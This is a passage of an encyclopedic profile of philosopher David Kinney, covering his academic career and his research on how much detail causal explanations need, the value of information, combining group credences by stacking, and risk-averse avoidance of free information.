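# David Kinney: career, research and the path to a critique of longtermism

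## Education and academic posts, from Dartmouth to Washington University

David B. Kinney is a philosopher of science and cognitive scientist. He has been an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis since July 2024. Most of his research is about causation: how scientists and ordinary people pick out causes, how much detail a causal explanation needs, and how reasoners with limited time and memory can cope with a complicated world.

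In August 2022 Kinney posted an essay, "Longtermism and Computational Complexity", on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future largely determine what we ought to do now, at least in some of our most important decisions. A longtermist has to follow long, branching chains of causes to estimate how an act today will change the world over centuries or more. Kinney argued that this may take too much computation for the view to guide anybody. The objection also bears on efforts to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, since longtermism supplies one of the arguments for them.

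### Dartmouth and the London School of Economics

Kinney studied philosophy at Dartmouth College from 2007 to 2011, graduating with a BA with high honors. In *David B. Kinney on the Philosophy of Science*, an episode of the Santa Fe Institute's podcast Complexity, Kinney recalled being a "pretty wayward" student until two professors, Christine Thomas and Sam Levey, encouraged an undergraduate thesis on the philosophy of probability. Kinney did not yet plan an academic career and worked as a paralegal for two years. A $20,000 scholarship for study abroad was followed by an MSc in Philosophy and Public Policy at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2013–2014, which Kinney completed with distinction. After another year in the private sector, Kinney returned to the LSE for a PhD, which lasted from September 2015 to August 2019.

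The philosopher of science Karl Popper founded the LSE's philosophy department, and its members still work mostly on questions connected to the sciences or public life. At the LSE, Kinney learned decision theory, the study of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, and formal epistemology, the mathematical representation of belief and knowledge. This training changed Kinney's approach to probability. Kinney's undergraduate thesis had been about what probability is, but by the time of the podcast Kinney was content with the standard mathematical definition and had published nothing on whether probabilities are objective or subjective.

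Kinney won the LSE's Popper Prize for graduate work in 2018 with a paper on the "problem of old evidence". Scientists often take a fact they already know as support for a new theory, but on the usual account of learning, a fact that a person is already certain of cannot change that person's other degrees of belief. Kinney also taught undergraduate classes in subjects including logic, philosophy of science and business ethics, and won the department's class teacher award in 2016 and 2019.

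### Smoking, lung cancer and the LSE thesis

The thesis is about causal models, and nearly everything Kinney has written since uses its vocabulary. An example Kinney often uses, smoking and lung cancer, is enough to introduce that vocabulary.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose we know almost nothing about Jones and have a credence of 0.2 that Jones smokes. Suppose also that 15% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer (made-up figures). Our credence that Jones will get lung cancer should then be 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.038.

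A causal model is a set of variables with a statement of which ones influence which. In this example, stress makes people smoke, and smoking both stains the fingers yellow and causes lung cancer. To turn this into a Bayesian network, we draw arrows from stress to smoking, from smoking to yellow fingers and from smoking to lung cancer. We then attach the probability of each variable given those that point to it.

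The network distinguishes evidence from causes. If half of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, seeing Jones's yellow fingers should raise our credence that Jones smokes from 0.2 to about 0.71, and our credence in lung cancer from 0.038 to about 0.11. Cleaning the fingers, however, would not lower Jones's risk of cancer. Once we know that Jones smokes, our credence in lung cancer is 0.15, regardless of finger color or stress. Philosophers say that smoking "screens off" the other two variables from the cancer.

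Screening off is part of the Causal Markov Condition, a rule that links the arrows to the probabilities. The other part, as Kinney explained it to Complexity, is that when two variables are correlated, either one causes the other or they share a common cause. Researchers can therefore test a causal model against data, but they cannot use the condition to determine whether they have left out a variable. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist most closely associated with causal models, derives it only by assuming there are no unmeasured common causes.

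Screening off also saves a great deal of calculation. Four yes-or-no variables can combine in 16 ways, and a full table of their probabilities needs 15 separate numbers, while the network above needs seven. With 30 variables, the table needs more than a billion numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than one arrow pointing to it needs 59. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows manageably as the problem gets larger. Working through the full table is intractable because the table doubles in size with every new variable. Networks help when there are few arrows, but when there are many and they cross, the calculation can become intractable again, which is the difficulty behind the 2022 essay.

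Granularity is how finely a description divides up its subject. For example, "smoked 14 cigarettes a day" is finer than "smoked". A model that distinguishes every daily total from 0 to 40 cigarettes needs 41 probabilities for lung cancer, while one that only distinguishes smokers from non-smokers needs two. Somebody has to choose the variables before causal reasoning can begin, and the arrows in a causal model don't determine that choice.

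Kinney (2019), in *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation*, set out to find the best level of detail for such variables. Katie Steele, Luc Bovens and Jonathan Birch supervised the thesis, and Kinney credits Steele especially with helping to shape its central idea. That idea uses the value of information, which is how much better a person can expect to choose after learning something than before. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient needs to know that the patient smoked, but perhaps not the date of every cigarette. If the extra detail could not improve any choice the doctor faces, the explanation can leave it out. The best explanation therefore depends on who wants it and what that person has to decide. Kinney made the same point about physics when the Santa Fe Institute announced Kinney's next post, saying that information about quantum-level details may be worth nothing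 to people facing "chemical, biological, or economic choices".

The rest of the thesis prepares for this account or extends it. Kinney first argues that a phenomenon rarely has only one level of detail at which we can explain it causally. On that basis, Kinney rejects "causal exclusion" arguments, which hold that a cause at one level, such as brain chemistry, rules out a cause of the same effect at another level, such as a decision. In the second chapter, Kinney argues that existing measures of explanatory power do not track how deep explanations at different levels of detail are. After the central chapter, Kinney applies the value of information to how scientists can discover what a thing consists of, as opposed to what causes it. The last two chapters are more technical. In one, Kinney rebuts a popular argument that the probabilities used in sciences such as biology or economics can be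 objective chances. The other deals with Bayesian networks that contain ranges of probability, such as "between 0.1 and 0.2", instead of exact numbers.

### The Santa Fe Institute

Kinney applied for about 80 jobs in the last year of the PhD, got two interviews and received one offer. This was an Omidyar Postdoctoral Fellowship at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which Kinney held from September 2019 to August 2021. Researchers from many disciplines work at the institute, studying complex systems that range from the molecules in a cell to whole societies. Kinney had found it more or less by accident, by following citations in computer science papers on coarse-graining and noticing the institute's name below the byline of an older article.

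At Santa Fe, Kinney worked with scientists as well as philosophers. Kinney and Christopher Kempes studied how astronomers should reason about possible signs of life on other planets. Kinney also wrote an essay with the physicist David Wolpert that discussed mathematicians as reasoners who make mistakes. It won the $5,000 second prize in the Foundational Questions Institute's 2020 contest. The judges called its discussion of mathematicians "novel and interesting", according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Recent SFI achievements*.

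Working among scientists also suited Kinney's idea of how to do philosophy. On Complexity, Kinney borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Clark Glymour. A "Socratic" inquirer tries to define a concept, such as knowledge or causation, by listing its necessary and sufficient conditions. A "Euclidean" one lays down assumptions and finds out what follows, as Euclid did without giving a useful definition of a point. Kinney favours the second way and regards the theory of causal models as a good example, since its founders never gave necessary and sufficient conditions for X to cause Y. Kinney acknowledges that the method's conclusions hold only if the starting assumptions fit the world.

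Kinney's largest project at the Santa Fe Institute was a course that taught computational text analysis to humanities scholars, funded by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US government agency. Kinney was project director and the cognitive scientist Simon DeDeo was co-director. Carrie Cowan, Santa Fe's director for education, had recruited them both to design it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Have you no humanities*. Kinney's application, *Foundations and Applications of Cultural Analytics in the Humanities*, named graduate students with no background in statistics or programming as the main audience. Many of them could already run ready-made software on a collection of novels or court records, and the course aimed to teach them the probability theory behind the results. The plan included eight hours of online teaching with 20 hours of exercises and reading, and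 then a one-week workshop in Santa Fe for a smaller group. One unit covered the effect of granularity on understanding, a topic from Kinney's own research. According to the application, comparing the outputs of GPT and BERT, two early language models, is hard without a grasp of the underlying probability.

The size of the grant is slightly uncertain. Kinney's curriculum vitae lists $229,639, while NEH (2020), in its list of awards for July of that year, gives $247,932, the full amount requested. Kinney moved to Princeton in September 2021, and Princeton University's *Foundations and Applications of Cultural Analytics in the Humanities* records an NEH project there from that month until August 2023, under Meredith Martin of the English department. A transfer of part of the money might explain the difference, but that is a guess. Kinney and DeDeo ran the online course from September to November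 2021 and taught the institute together until 2023.

### Princeton

From September 2021 to August 2023, Kinney was a postdoctoral research associate at Princeton University. He worked jointly in the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's Concepts and Cognition Lab, part of the cognitive science program, and the University Center for Human Values, which focuses on ethics and public life. For the center, he led a workshop for final-year students writing theses on values and public life.

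At the laboratory, Kinney could run experiments on people, an opportunity that London and Santa Fe had not offered. The thesis was about how much detail a reasoner *ought* to want in a causal explanation. Kinney and Lombrozo could now test how much detail people actually prefer, and they published their main results in two psychology journals in 2024. The longtermism essay also dates from the Princeton years. In November 2022, three months after posting it, Kinney gave a talk titled "Computational Complexity and Consequentialism" at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre for academic research on how to do the most good.

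Kinney won the Philosophy of Science Association's Ernest Nagel Early-Career Scholar Essay Award in 2022 for a paper on combining the credences of a group. Kinney was one of two winners that year, with Fons DeWulf of Tilburg University. Kinney's curriculum vitae dates the prize to 2022 in the list of publications and to 2023 in the list of awards, but the association lists two other winners for 2023.

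### Yale and Google Research

Kinney next held a one-year lectureship in Yale University's psychology department, from August 2023 to May 2024. He taught an introduction to cognitive science and a course on research methods in the autumn, then multivariate statistics and "The Cognitive Science of Large Language Models" in the spring.

From October 2023 to December 2024, Kinney was also a visiting faculty researcher at Google Research, overlapping first with the position at Yale and then with the one at Washington University. On PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Kinney described the work at Google as being on "responsible AI and human-centered technology". The work led to research on fairness in prediction algorithms and on the cultural knowledge of language models.

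Kinney returned to the question of granularity in March 2024, when he organised a meeting of Google and Santa Fe researchers on how AI developers should represent the society in which people will use their systems. The organisers wrote in the Santa Fe Institute's *Causation complexity cognition and representation for responsible AI* that developers need a "Goldilocks zone", because a representation that is too simple leads to irresponsible design and one that is too complex is intractable. Kinney had also referred to Goldilocks years earlier, in the title of an LSE blog post about scientific explanation.

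### Washington University

Washington University in St. Louis announced Kinney's appointment for the fall of 2024 in *David Kinney to WashU*, and Kinney started as an assistant professor that July. The post is Kinney's first professorship and covers both the philosophy department and the Philosophy-Neuroscience-Psychology program. Kinney has taught an introductory course on the mind and brain there, a course on methods of inquiry in the cognitive sciences and a graduate seminar in the philosophy of mind. In mid-2026, the university's staff pages still listed Kinney with the same title. The LSE added Kinney's 2019 thesis to its online repository in January 2026.

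Kinney's most substantial philosophy paper of this period, *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* (2025), is about why people have outright beliefs at all. Someone with a credence for everything seems to have no need simply to believe that it will rain, or that Jones smokes. A common answer is that treating what we believe as settled makes it easier to update the rest of our credences. The philosopher Julia Staffel cast doubt on this in 2019. Kinney argues that the shortcut in Staffel's model is just as intractable as the exact calculation it is meant to replace, and proposes a different, tractable shortcut that depends on beliefs about what influences what. For example, someone who simply believes that stress affects lung cancer only through smoking can leave stress out of the calculation once they know whether Jones smokes.

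## How much detail a causal explanation needs

Jones smoked and developed lung cancer. A doctor could explain the cancer by saying that Jones was a smoker, by giving the number of cigarettes, or by listing the date and time of each one. All three explanations may be true. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the details just right*, calls the question of which is best the "Goldilocks problem", a name he takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson. Most philosophers of science accept that physics could in principle describe everything, so biology and economics always leave something out. Kinney argues that to justify having those sciences at all, we need to know why a less detailed explanation is sometimes better.

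### More detail, or just enough

One answer is that less detail is never better, only more convenient. Anyone who knows how many cigarettes Jones smoked also knows that Jones smoked, so the finer description includes everything in the coarser one. Detail can also show how a cause brings about its effect. The "new mechanists", philosophers interested mainly in explanation in biology, object to models that only link inputs to outputs. Such models don't show what is "under the hood", a phrase that *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) quotes from two of these philosophers. Someone who knows how smoke damages lung cells seems to understand Jones's cancer better than someone who has only seen the statistics.

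But this answer sets no limit on how much detail to include. Nobody could follow an explanation that mentioned every particle in Jones's lungs. Franklin-Hall considers the mechanists' account plausible but incomplete. According to the introduction to *Levels of Explanation*, philosophers now widely accept that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level.

A second answer is that a cause should be exactly as specific as its effect requires. Philosophers call this proportionality, and the standard example comes from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon has learned to peck at all red targets and no others. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was scarlet" is true, but it wrongly suggests that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson one. "The target was colored" is too broad, since the pigeon ignores blue. "The target was red" has the right amount of detail. This answer is appealing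 because it shows why extra detail makes the explanation worse, regardless of what anyone wants the explanation for.

James Woodward made proportionality part of a wider theory in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. Woodward favors the description that gives the most information about when the effect will and will not occur. In Woodward's later work, "red or not" and "scarlet, another red, or not red" are equally proportional because we can tell from either one exactly when the pigeon will peck, so we may choose the simpler one. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* that Woodward's theory fails because it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favors explanations so general that they are almost empty.

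In *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations* (2019), Kinney argues that when causes only change the probability of their effects, more proportional causes do not generally give more abstract explanations. Grouping scarlet with crimson loses no information, because the pigeon treats them alike. But 14 and 15 cigarettes a day presumably carry slightly different risks, so grouping them loses a little information about who will get cancer. Keeping every informative detail would therefore soon mean counting every cigarette.

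Kinney and Lombrozo returned to this point in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on The Brains Blog. People say "smoking causes lung cancer" without specifying how many cigarettes it takes, how much tar they contain or how many years a person smokes, even though a claim with those details would capture more of how the risk varies. Kinney and Lombrozo call this "lossy compression", the term engineers use for shrinking a file by discarding some of its content.

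### What detail is worth

Kinney's own answer, also the central idea of the LSE thesis, is that an explanation has the right amount of detail for a person if it includes all the information that person would pay for and none that they consider worthless. Decision theory supplies the price. Let O be something the agent could observe, such as how much Jones smokes, and let EU(a) be the expected utility of an action a, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. EU(a | o) is the same average once the agent has observed the result o. The value of information is then:

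VOI(O) = Σ p(o) × max EU(a | o) − max EU(a)

The first term is what the agent can expect from looking first and then taking the best action, averaged over everything they might see. The second is what they can expect from choosing without looking first. The value of the extra detail is the value of the finer information minus the value of the coarser information.

In Kinney's example, a life-insurance agent named Smith must decide whether to sell Jones a policy. Suppose Smith already knows that Jones smokes. Half of smokers are light smokers with a 5% risk of lung cancer, and half are heavy smokers with a 25% risk, so the overall risk is 15% (the figures are made up). Either policy earns $1,000 if Jones does not get cancer. If he does, a small policy loses $9,000 and a large one loses $24,000. Refusing to sell earns nothing.

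| What Smith knows about Jones | Risk of cancer | Expected profit, small policy | Expected profit, large policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoker | 15% | −$500 | −$2,750 |
| Light smoker | 5% | $500 | −$250 |
| Heavy smoker | 25% | −$1,500 | −$5,250 |

With the small policy, Smith would turn Jones away if she knew only that Jones smoked, and would earn nothing. If she could find out how much Jones smoked, she would sell to a light smoker and refuse a heavy one. The detail is worth 0.5 × $500 + 0.5 × $0 − $0, or $250. With the large policy, Smith would refuse in every case, so the same detail is worth nothing.

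Whether Jones smokes at all still matters for the large policy. If Smith has a credence of 0.2 that Jones smokes and non-smokers have a 1% risk, selling without asking has an expected profit of $50. Asking first, and selling only to a non-smoker, raises it to $600. "Jones is a smoker" is therefore the right level of detail for Smith when she sells large policies but too coarse when she sells small ones, even though the facts about smoking are the same in both cases.

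### Grouping data into variables

Smith has only two kinds of smoker to consider, but scientists may start with thousands of measurements and not know which ones belong together. In papers from 2015 to 2017, Chalupka and colleagues developed a method for grouping them called causal feature learning. It groups two values of a cause if setting the cause to one or the other would make no difference to the probability of any effect. It groups two values of an effect if they are equally probable as each other whatever value the cause is set to.

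In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) argue that this method groups things people need to keep apart and separates things they could safely group. Their example uses invented probabilities of dying at different ages. The last column follows from the utilities they assign to an imaginary person who enjoys smoking, especially Marlboros, but would rather live longer.

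| Smoking habit | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 |

The original method separates the two kinds of smoker because their probabilities differ by a fraction of a percentage point. It also groups dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two are equally likely in every row.

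Kinney and Watson's "pragmatic" version groups effects only if the agent values them equally. It sorts causes into those that give the highest expected utility and all the rest. Smoking either brand has a lower expected utility than not smoking, so the two brands are grouped together, while early and late deaths stay separate because the agent values them differently. The rule for causes is blunt, because it discards the difference of 43 between the two brands, which might still matter to a person who cannot quit.

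To apply this to real data, the researcher lists observed causes and effects with the utility of each pair. The algorithm estimates the expected utility of each cause by regression, then clusters causes with similar expected utilities and effects with similar utilities. A hidden common cause could have produced some of these correlations, so the researcher intervenes on each group of causes to find out which is best. This may take far fewer experiments than testing every original value. Kinney and Watson prove that these initial groups are wrong only in a "measure zero" set of cases, which amounts to exact numerical coincidences. They add that the proof is significant only if measure is the right way to judge how likely such cases are.

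They tried both methods on 13,140 weeks of wind and sea-temperature records from the equatorial Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including those behind El Niño and La Niña. For an imaginary agent who strongly preferred water near 26°C, the pragmatic method found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind that causes El Niño. The algorithm worked as its designers intended, but they invented the preferences, so we learn little from the test about whether the patterns would help a real forecaster or fisherman.

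### How people choose a level of detail

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024), tested whether people make this kind of trade-off themselves, in six online experiments with nearly 2,400 American adults. They measure how much a cause C tells us about an effect E, in bits, as:

Σ q(c) p(e | do(c)) log₂ [p(e | do(c)) / p(e)]

Here do(c) means that somebody sets C to the value c, as in an experiment, and q(c) is the probability that they do so. The information lost through compression is the figure for the detailed variable minus the figure for the coarser one.

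In the first experiment, 450 participants read about an invented mushroom, rock or insect. The insect, the "Bricofly", developed blue wings in 70% of cases when its larvae grew up in a warm, dry tank and in 1% of cases when the tank was cold. For a warm, humid tank the figure was 70%, 85% or 98%, depending on the participant. Participants then rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, from −3 to 3. The claim "A warm tank causes blue wings" loses no information when the humid-tank figure is 70%, 0.01 bits when it is 85% and 0.06 bits when it is 98%. The share of people who rated this claim above the one about a warm, humid tank fell from 36% to 21% to 10%.

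A second experiment, with 483 people and larger losses of information, gave 39%, 10% and 2%. In both experiments, participants on average preferred the simpler claim when it lost no information, though most individuals did not rate it strictly higher even then. Information loss reliably affected how people compared the two claims in the first experiment, but the effect was modest, as the statistical model explained only about 8% of the variation in those comparisons. A third experiment, with 458 people, ruled out the explanation that participants were just looking for the cause that made the biggest difference to the probability of the effect.

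The fourth experiment added a decision about which headache medicines to stock in an imagined pharmacy. Type-1 Reptol worked for 85% or 98% of patients, Type-2 Reptol for 70%, and another drug for only 1%. Some participants had to stock anything that worked for at least 50% of patients, so the type of Reptol made no difference to their decision. For others the threshold was 80%, and only Type-1 qualified. The first group rated "Reptol reduces headaches" about as highly as the claim about Type-1, while the second clearly preferred the Type-1 claim.

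In this experiment, Kinney and Lombrozo excluded 408 participants who failed comprehension checks and kept 372, although including everyone gave similar results. In some of the checks, they also asked whether participants would stock Reptol "regardless of whether it is Type-1 or Type-2", which may have prompted the answer that the theory predicts. In the fifth experiment, they dropped those questions and asked 400 people to describe in their own words what they had learned. Participants with the lower threshold were again more likely to lump the two types together.

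The sixth experiment tested whether people were leaving out irrelevant detail only out of politeness to their listeners. In it, 202 people played a game in which they bought a note card for their own later use. One card showed only that mushrooms were stronger remedies than flowers, and the other ranked all five remedies. Most people chose the full ranking when both cards cost 100 coins. When the full ranking cost 120, more people chose the short card, especially if the mushrooms differed little in strength. In a further version with 182 people, the price again made a difference, but the value of the lost information had no significant effect. These results are therefore stronger evidence that people consider the price of information than that they consider the value of what they give up.

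### What a speaker's level of detail reveals

If people choose detail according to what they care about, a listener should be able to infer what a speaker cares about from the detail they include. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, tested this with claims about social groups. In one scenario, at schools with few recent immigrants, 60% of students passed a math test if the school was majority-white and 45% if it was majority-non-white. At schools with many recent immigrants, the figures were 25% and 10%. One teacher says that attending a school with few recent immigrants improves math performance. Another says that attending a *majority-white* school with few recent immigrants does.

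Suppose a school is adequate if 30% of its students pass. Both kinds of school with few immigrants then qualify, so the explanation need not mention race. With a threshold of 50%, only the majority-white schools qualify. Kinney and Lombrozo predicted that people could infer any one of three things (the data, the speaker's threshold and the speaker's claim) from the other two.

After a preliminary experiment with 469 people, they tested each inference separately. In the first test, 289 people chose a claim for a county report and were more likely to choose the detailed one if the county's threshold was 50%. Another 147 people saw both teachers' claims and judged which teacher favored the 30% threshold. About 68% picked the one who made the simpler claim, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Finally, 416 people learned a teacher's claim and threshold and chose which of three data sets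 the teacher had seen. Their choices mostly fitted the predictions.

The "values" in these experiments are narrow. Participants inferred what pass rate a teacher considered adequate, not whether the teacher was prejudiced. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that such inferences may partly explain why we object to some generalizations about race or gender. They also point out that a speaker may mention race to track and correct inequality. A listener can infer from the level of detail that a speaker finds some information useful, but not what the speaker wants to use it for.

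### Does explanation depend on interests or on the world?

An obvious objection to Kinney's account is that the causes of Jones's cancer don't depend on what Smith sells. Franklin-Hall calls a standard for the right level of detail that does not depend on anyone's interests a "holy grail" for the philosophy of science. Kinney replies that such a standard is not worth looking for. He argues that nature determines which theories are true, but that we can state the truth in more or less detail, and what we care about will always guide that choice. Kinney and Watson respond to a similar complaint, that their algorithm merely "regurgitates" an agent's interests, by saying that scientific discovery is itself goal-directed.

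The reply answers the charge that anything goes. Smith's interests cannot make smoking harmless or give value to a detail that has no bearing on the outcome. If light and heavy smokers had the same risk of cancer, knowing which kind Jones was would be worth nothing to Smith under either policy. Kinney and Lombrozo also prove that, for an agent who only wants to predict the effect accurately, the value of lost information equals the number of bits lost, under a standard way of scoring predictions. For such an agent, who has no practical stake in the outcome, the measure is much like Woodward's.

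The objection is harder to answer when the goal is understanding. Smith needs information about Jones before she sells the policy, whereas the explanation comes after Jones is ill. Kinney links the two by holding that Smith should prefer explanations containing the kind of detail she would have paid for. Someone who wants to understand the cancer but has no decision to make could reasonably reject that link. Kinney partly concedes the point in a reply to a reader, saying that "blue sky" research is worthwhile and that the account only explains why we *sometimes* prefer less detail. The account is therefore more convincing as a guide to choosing a model for a purpose than as a general theory of what makes an explanation deep.

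### How people judge and how they should

Kinney and Lombrozo intend their theory both to describe how people reason and to set a standard for reasoning well. The experiments support the theory as a description, at least for Americans judging simple, unfamiliar cases in a few minutes. They tested general claims such as "Reptol reduces headaches", and explanations of single events like Jones's cancer may work differently. Kinney and Lombrozo cite a 2017 study by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which people preferred concrete explanations of particular events even when the extra detail did not help predict the effect. They also leave open whether scientists make the same trade-offs.

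The standard needs an argument that doesn't rest on how people behave, since people might all share a bad habit. Decision theory provides one: if a detail cannot improve any choice we face, we lose nothing by dropping it and we save effort. This would be true even if every participant had insisted on the longest description available. Experiments could still test whether the advice works in practice, for example by comparing how well people play the remedy game with each card, but Kinney and Lombrozo's main analysis covers only which card people bought.

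The argument also assumes that we know which choices we will face. Kinney and Lombrozo suggest that people may keep apparently useless information because their goals could change. Smith has no use for Jones's cigarette count while she sells only large policies. But if there is a 10% chance she will offer Jones a small one instead, the count is worth $25 to her today.

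## Probability, group judgment and prediction algorithms

Before deciding about Jones's policy, Smith might ask two doctors whether Jones will still be smoking in a year. One doctor's credence is 0.9 and the other's is 0.5. Smith needs one number for her calculation, so she has to combine the two credences.

### Averaging and stacking

The simplest method is to average the credences. With equal weights, the group's credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.7. If Smith trusts the first doctor more and uses weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 0.82. The philosophers Sarah Moss and Richard Pettigrew defend averaging, starting from the premise that the epistemic value of credences depends only on their accuracy.

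Kinney (2022), in *Why Average When You Can Stack?*, argues that this premise supports a different method. He proposes that, where possible, a group should use a technique called stacking to combine the statistical models its members used to reach their credences. David Wolpert, Kinney's co-author at Santa Fe, developed stacking in 1992 and later introduced Kinney to it. Kinney won the Nagel award for the paper.

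Suppose each doctor has a model that turns facts about a patient into a probability, and Smith has records of past patients. She sets one patient aside, fits both models to the other records and notes each model's prediction for that patient. She repeats this for every patient, a procedure called cross-validation. Then she chooses the weights that bring the combined predictions closest to what happened, and applies them to the two predictions for Jones.

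For example, suppose the models gave 0.9 and 0.5 for each of 100 past patients similar to Jones. If 82 were still smoking a year later, the weights with the smallest squared error are 0.8 and 0.2, and the group's credence for Jones is 0.82. If 95 were still smoking, the best weights are 1.125 and −0.125, and the group's credence is 0.95. An ordinary average can't be higher than the more confident doctor's credence. Le and Clarke (2016) allow negative weights and weights that don't add up to one. But the same weights would turn predictions of 0.99 and 0.1 into 1.10, so using them for credences requires a further rule to keep the results between 0 and 1.

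Le and Clarke also prove that, as data accumulate, stacking weights minimize the error that a Bayesian statistician would expect after seeing the data. This holds even if none of the models is true. In the 2021 preprint of the paper, Kinney uses this result to argue that stacking can produce accurate predictions from models that are all highly inaccurate.

Stacking needs the doctors' models, records that include the outcomes, and a new case that resembles the old ones. Many disagreements lack all three. Two advisers with credences of 0.9 and 0.5 that a new treaty will hold may have no formal model and no hundred similar treaties to check. Without outcomes there are no errors to minimize, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 only express how much we trust each adviser, as they do in averaging. Small samples also make the weights unstable. With ten patients instead of 100, the first doctor's weight would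 be 0.75 if eight were still smoking and 1 if nine were. *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (2018), which supports the method, acknowledges that cross-validation can be noisy.

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) offers a third approach, which starts from the evidence behind each person's credence. When the doctors have independent evidence and began at 0.5, it amounts to multiplying their odds. Two doctors at 0.9 each have odds of 9 to 1, so together they reach 81 to 1, a credence of about 0.99. That seems right if they noticed different things about Jones, but wrong if they read the same file. This method can work without a track record, but we have to know how far the evidence overlaps. Kinney's case for stacking is strongest in fields such as medicine, where there are usually records to learn from.

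### Can it be rational to refuse free information?

Smith assumed that asking the doctors could do no harm. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value for someone who always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. After hearing the doctors, Smith can still do whatever she would have done without them. She changes her plan only if another action now looks better, so she can expect to gain or break even.

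In *Risk Aversion and Elite-Group Ignorance* (2023), Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright, a philosopher at the LSE, argue that it can be rational for risk-averse people to turn down free information about their own advantages. But they think morality typically requires people to overcome this ignorance. If rational people always maximize expected utility, turning down such information is irrational, yet many people seem to avoid it. The philosopher Charles Mills called one form of this "white ignorance". In a 2016 Pew poll, 88% of Black Americans but only 50% of white Americans said that the police treat Black people less fairly.

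In their example, John, who is white, can buy a train ticket for $50 or borrow a roommate's pass for free. If a conductor examines the pass closely, John will pay a $250 fine. He has a credence of 0.2 that inspections are biased in favor of white passengers. If they are, he has a 10% chance of a close inspection, and if not, a 50% chance. His overall chance is 42%, so using the pass has an expected cost of $105, and he buys a ticket.

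If John could first find out whether inspections were biased, he would use the pass if they were, at an expected cost of $25, and otherwise buy a ticket. His expected cost would fall to $45 (0.2 × $25 + 0.8 × $50). By Good's reasoning, he should be willing to pay up to $5 for the information.

Kinney and Bright then replace expected utility with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which permits people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. We start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less. When John asks about the bias, he has a 2% chance of losing $250, an 80% chance of losing $50 and an 18% chance of losing nothing. With R(p) = p², the value of asking is:

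−250 + 0.98² × 200 + 0.18² × 50 = −56.30

If John doesn't ask, he is certain to lose $50, so he would pay up to $6.30 to stay ignorant. The information would be true, but it could lead him to the outcome he most wants to avoid. Kinney gave Complexity a less political example. A skier thinks there is a 5% chance of an avalanche and stays at home. Somebody offers to reveal whether the chance is 10% or 1%. The skier doesn't want to know, because hearing "1%" would persuade them to go skiing.

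John's race matters in this example. Kinney and Bright imagine Kelly, a person of color with the same attitudes to money and risk, who would buy a ticket whether or not inspections favor white passengers. The information would not lead Kelly to gamble, so Kelly has no reason to avoid it. They conclude that diversity training and information campaigns may achieve less than people hope, even if nobody finds the information upsetting. They would rather reduce inequalities directly.

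The example also requires John to overestimate his own danger. Criminologists have found that people who have not broken the law tend to overestimate the chance of punishment, but Kinney and Bright know of no study showing that members of elite groups overestimate it more than others do. They offer the model only as a possible explanation of elite ignorance.

The main objection is that John's refusal isn't rational, because it sets him against his future self. If he knew about the bias, using the pass would be worth −$47.50 by his own risk-averse standard, which is better than paying $50 for a ticket. He is therefore paying to prevent a choice he would later consider correct. Kinney accepted on Complexity that this is a fair point to challenge, and that information worth avoiding for one decision may be worth having over many. If John makes the trip 100 times, can borrow the pass every time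 and learns that inspections are biased, he can expect to save about $2,500, with almost no chance of ending up worse off than if he had bought tickets. Kinney and Bright reply that they only need Buchak's theory to be a sensible account of rationality, not the one true account.

Yong (2024), in *Risk, Rationality and (Information) Resistance*, accepts Buchak's theory for the sake of argument and shows how easily the result changes. In Yong's example, which uses the same numbers as the train-pass example, John sees one train passenger racially abusing another and must decide whether to step in. If he is certain to face this situation, he again prefers not to learn about the bias. If his credence that he will face it is only 0.5, he prefers to learn, because learning has a value of −36.6 and not learning −37.5. His preference switches at a credence of about 0.61. If he had started with a credence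 of 0.5 that the bias exists, it would switch at about 0.73. With a milder aversion to risk, R(p) = p^1.1, he would want the information even if he were certain to face the situation.

The original example still holds, but Yong's calculations weaken the political conclusion. People often hear about bias in policing or hiring long before any decision of their own depends on it, and even a risk-averse person has reason to listen at that early stage. Yong therefore favors teaching people early, or through games that distract them from the consequences, but says researchers should test the model before anyone relies on it.

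### How people with limited time and memory reason

Good's theorem also leaves out the effort of working out what new information implies. Under the standard rule for learning, conditionalization, our credence in H after learning E should be our old credence in "H and E" divided by our old credence in E. This calculation becomes intractable when there are many facts to keep track of.

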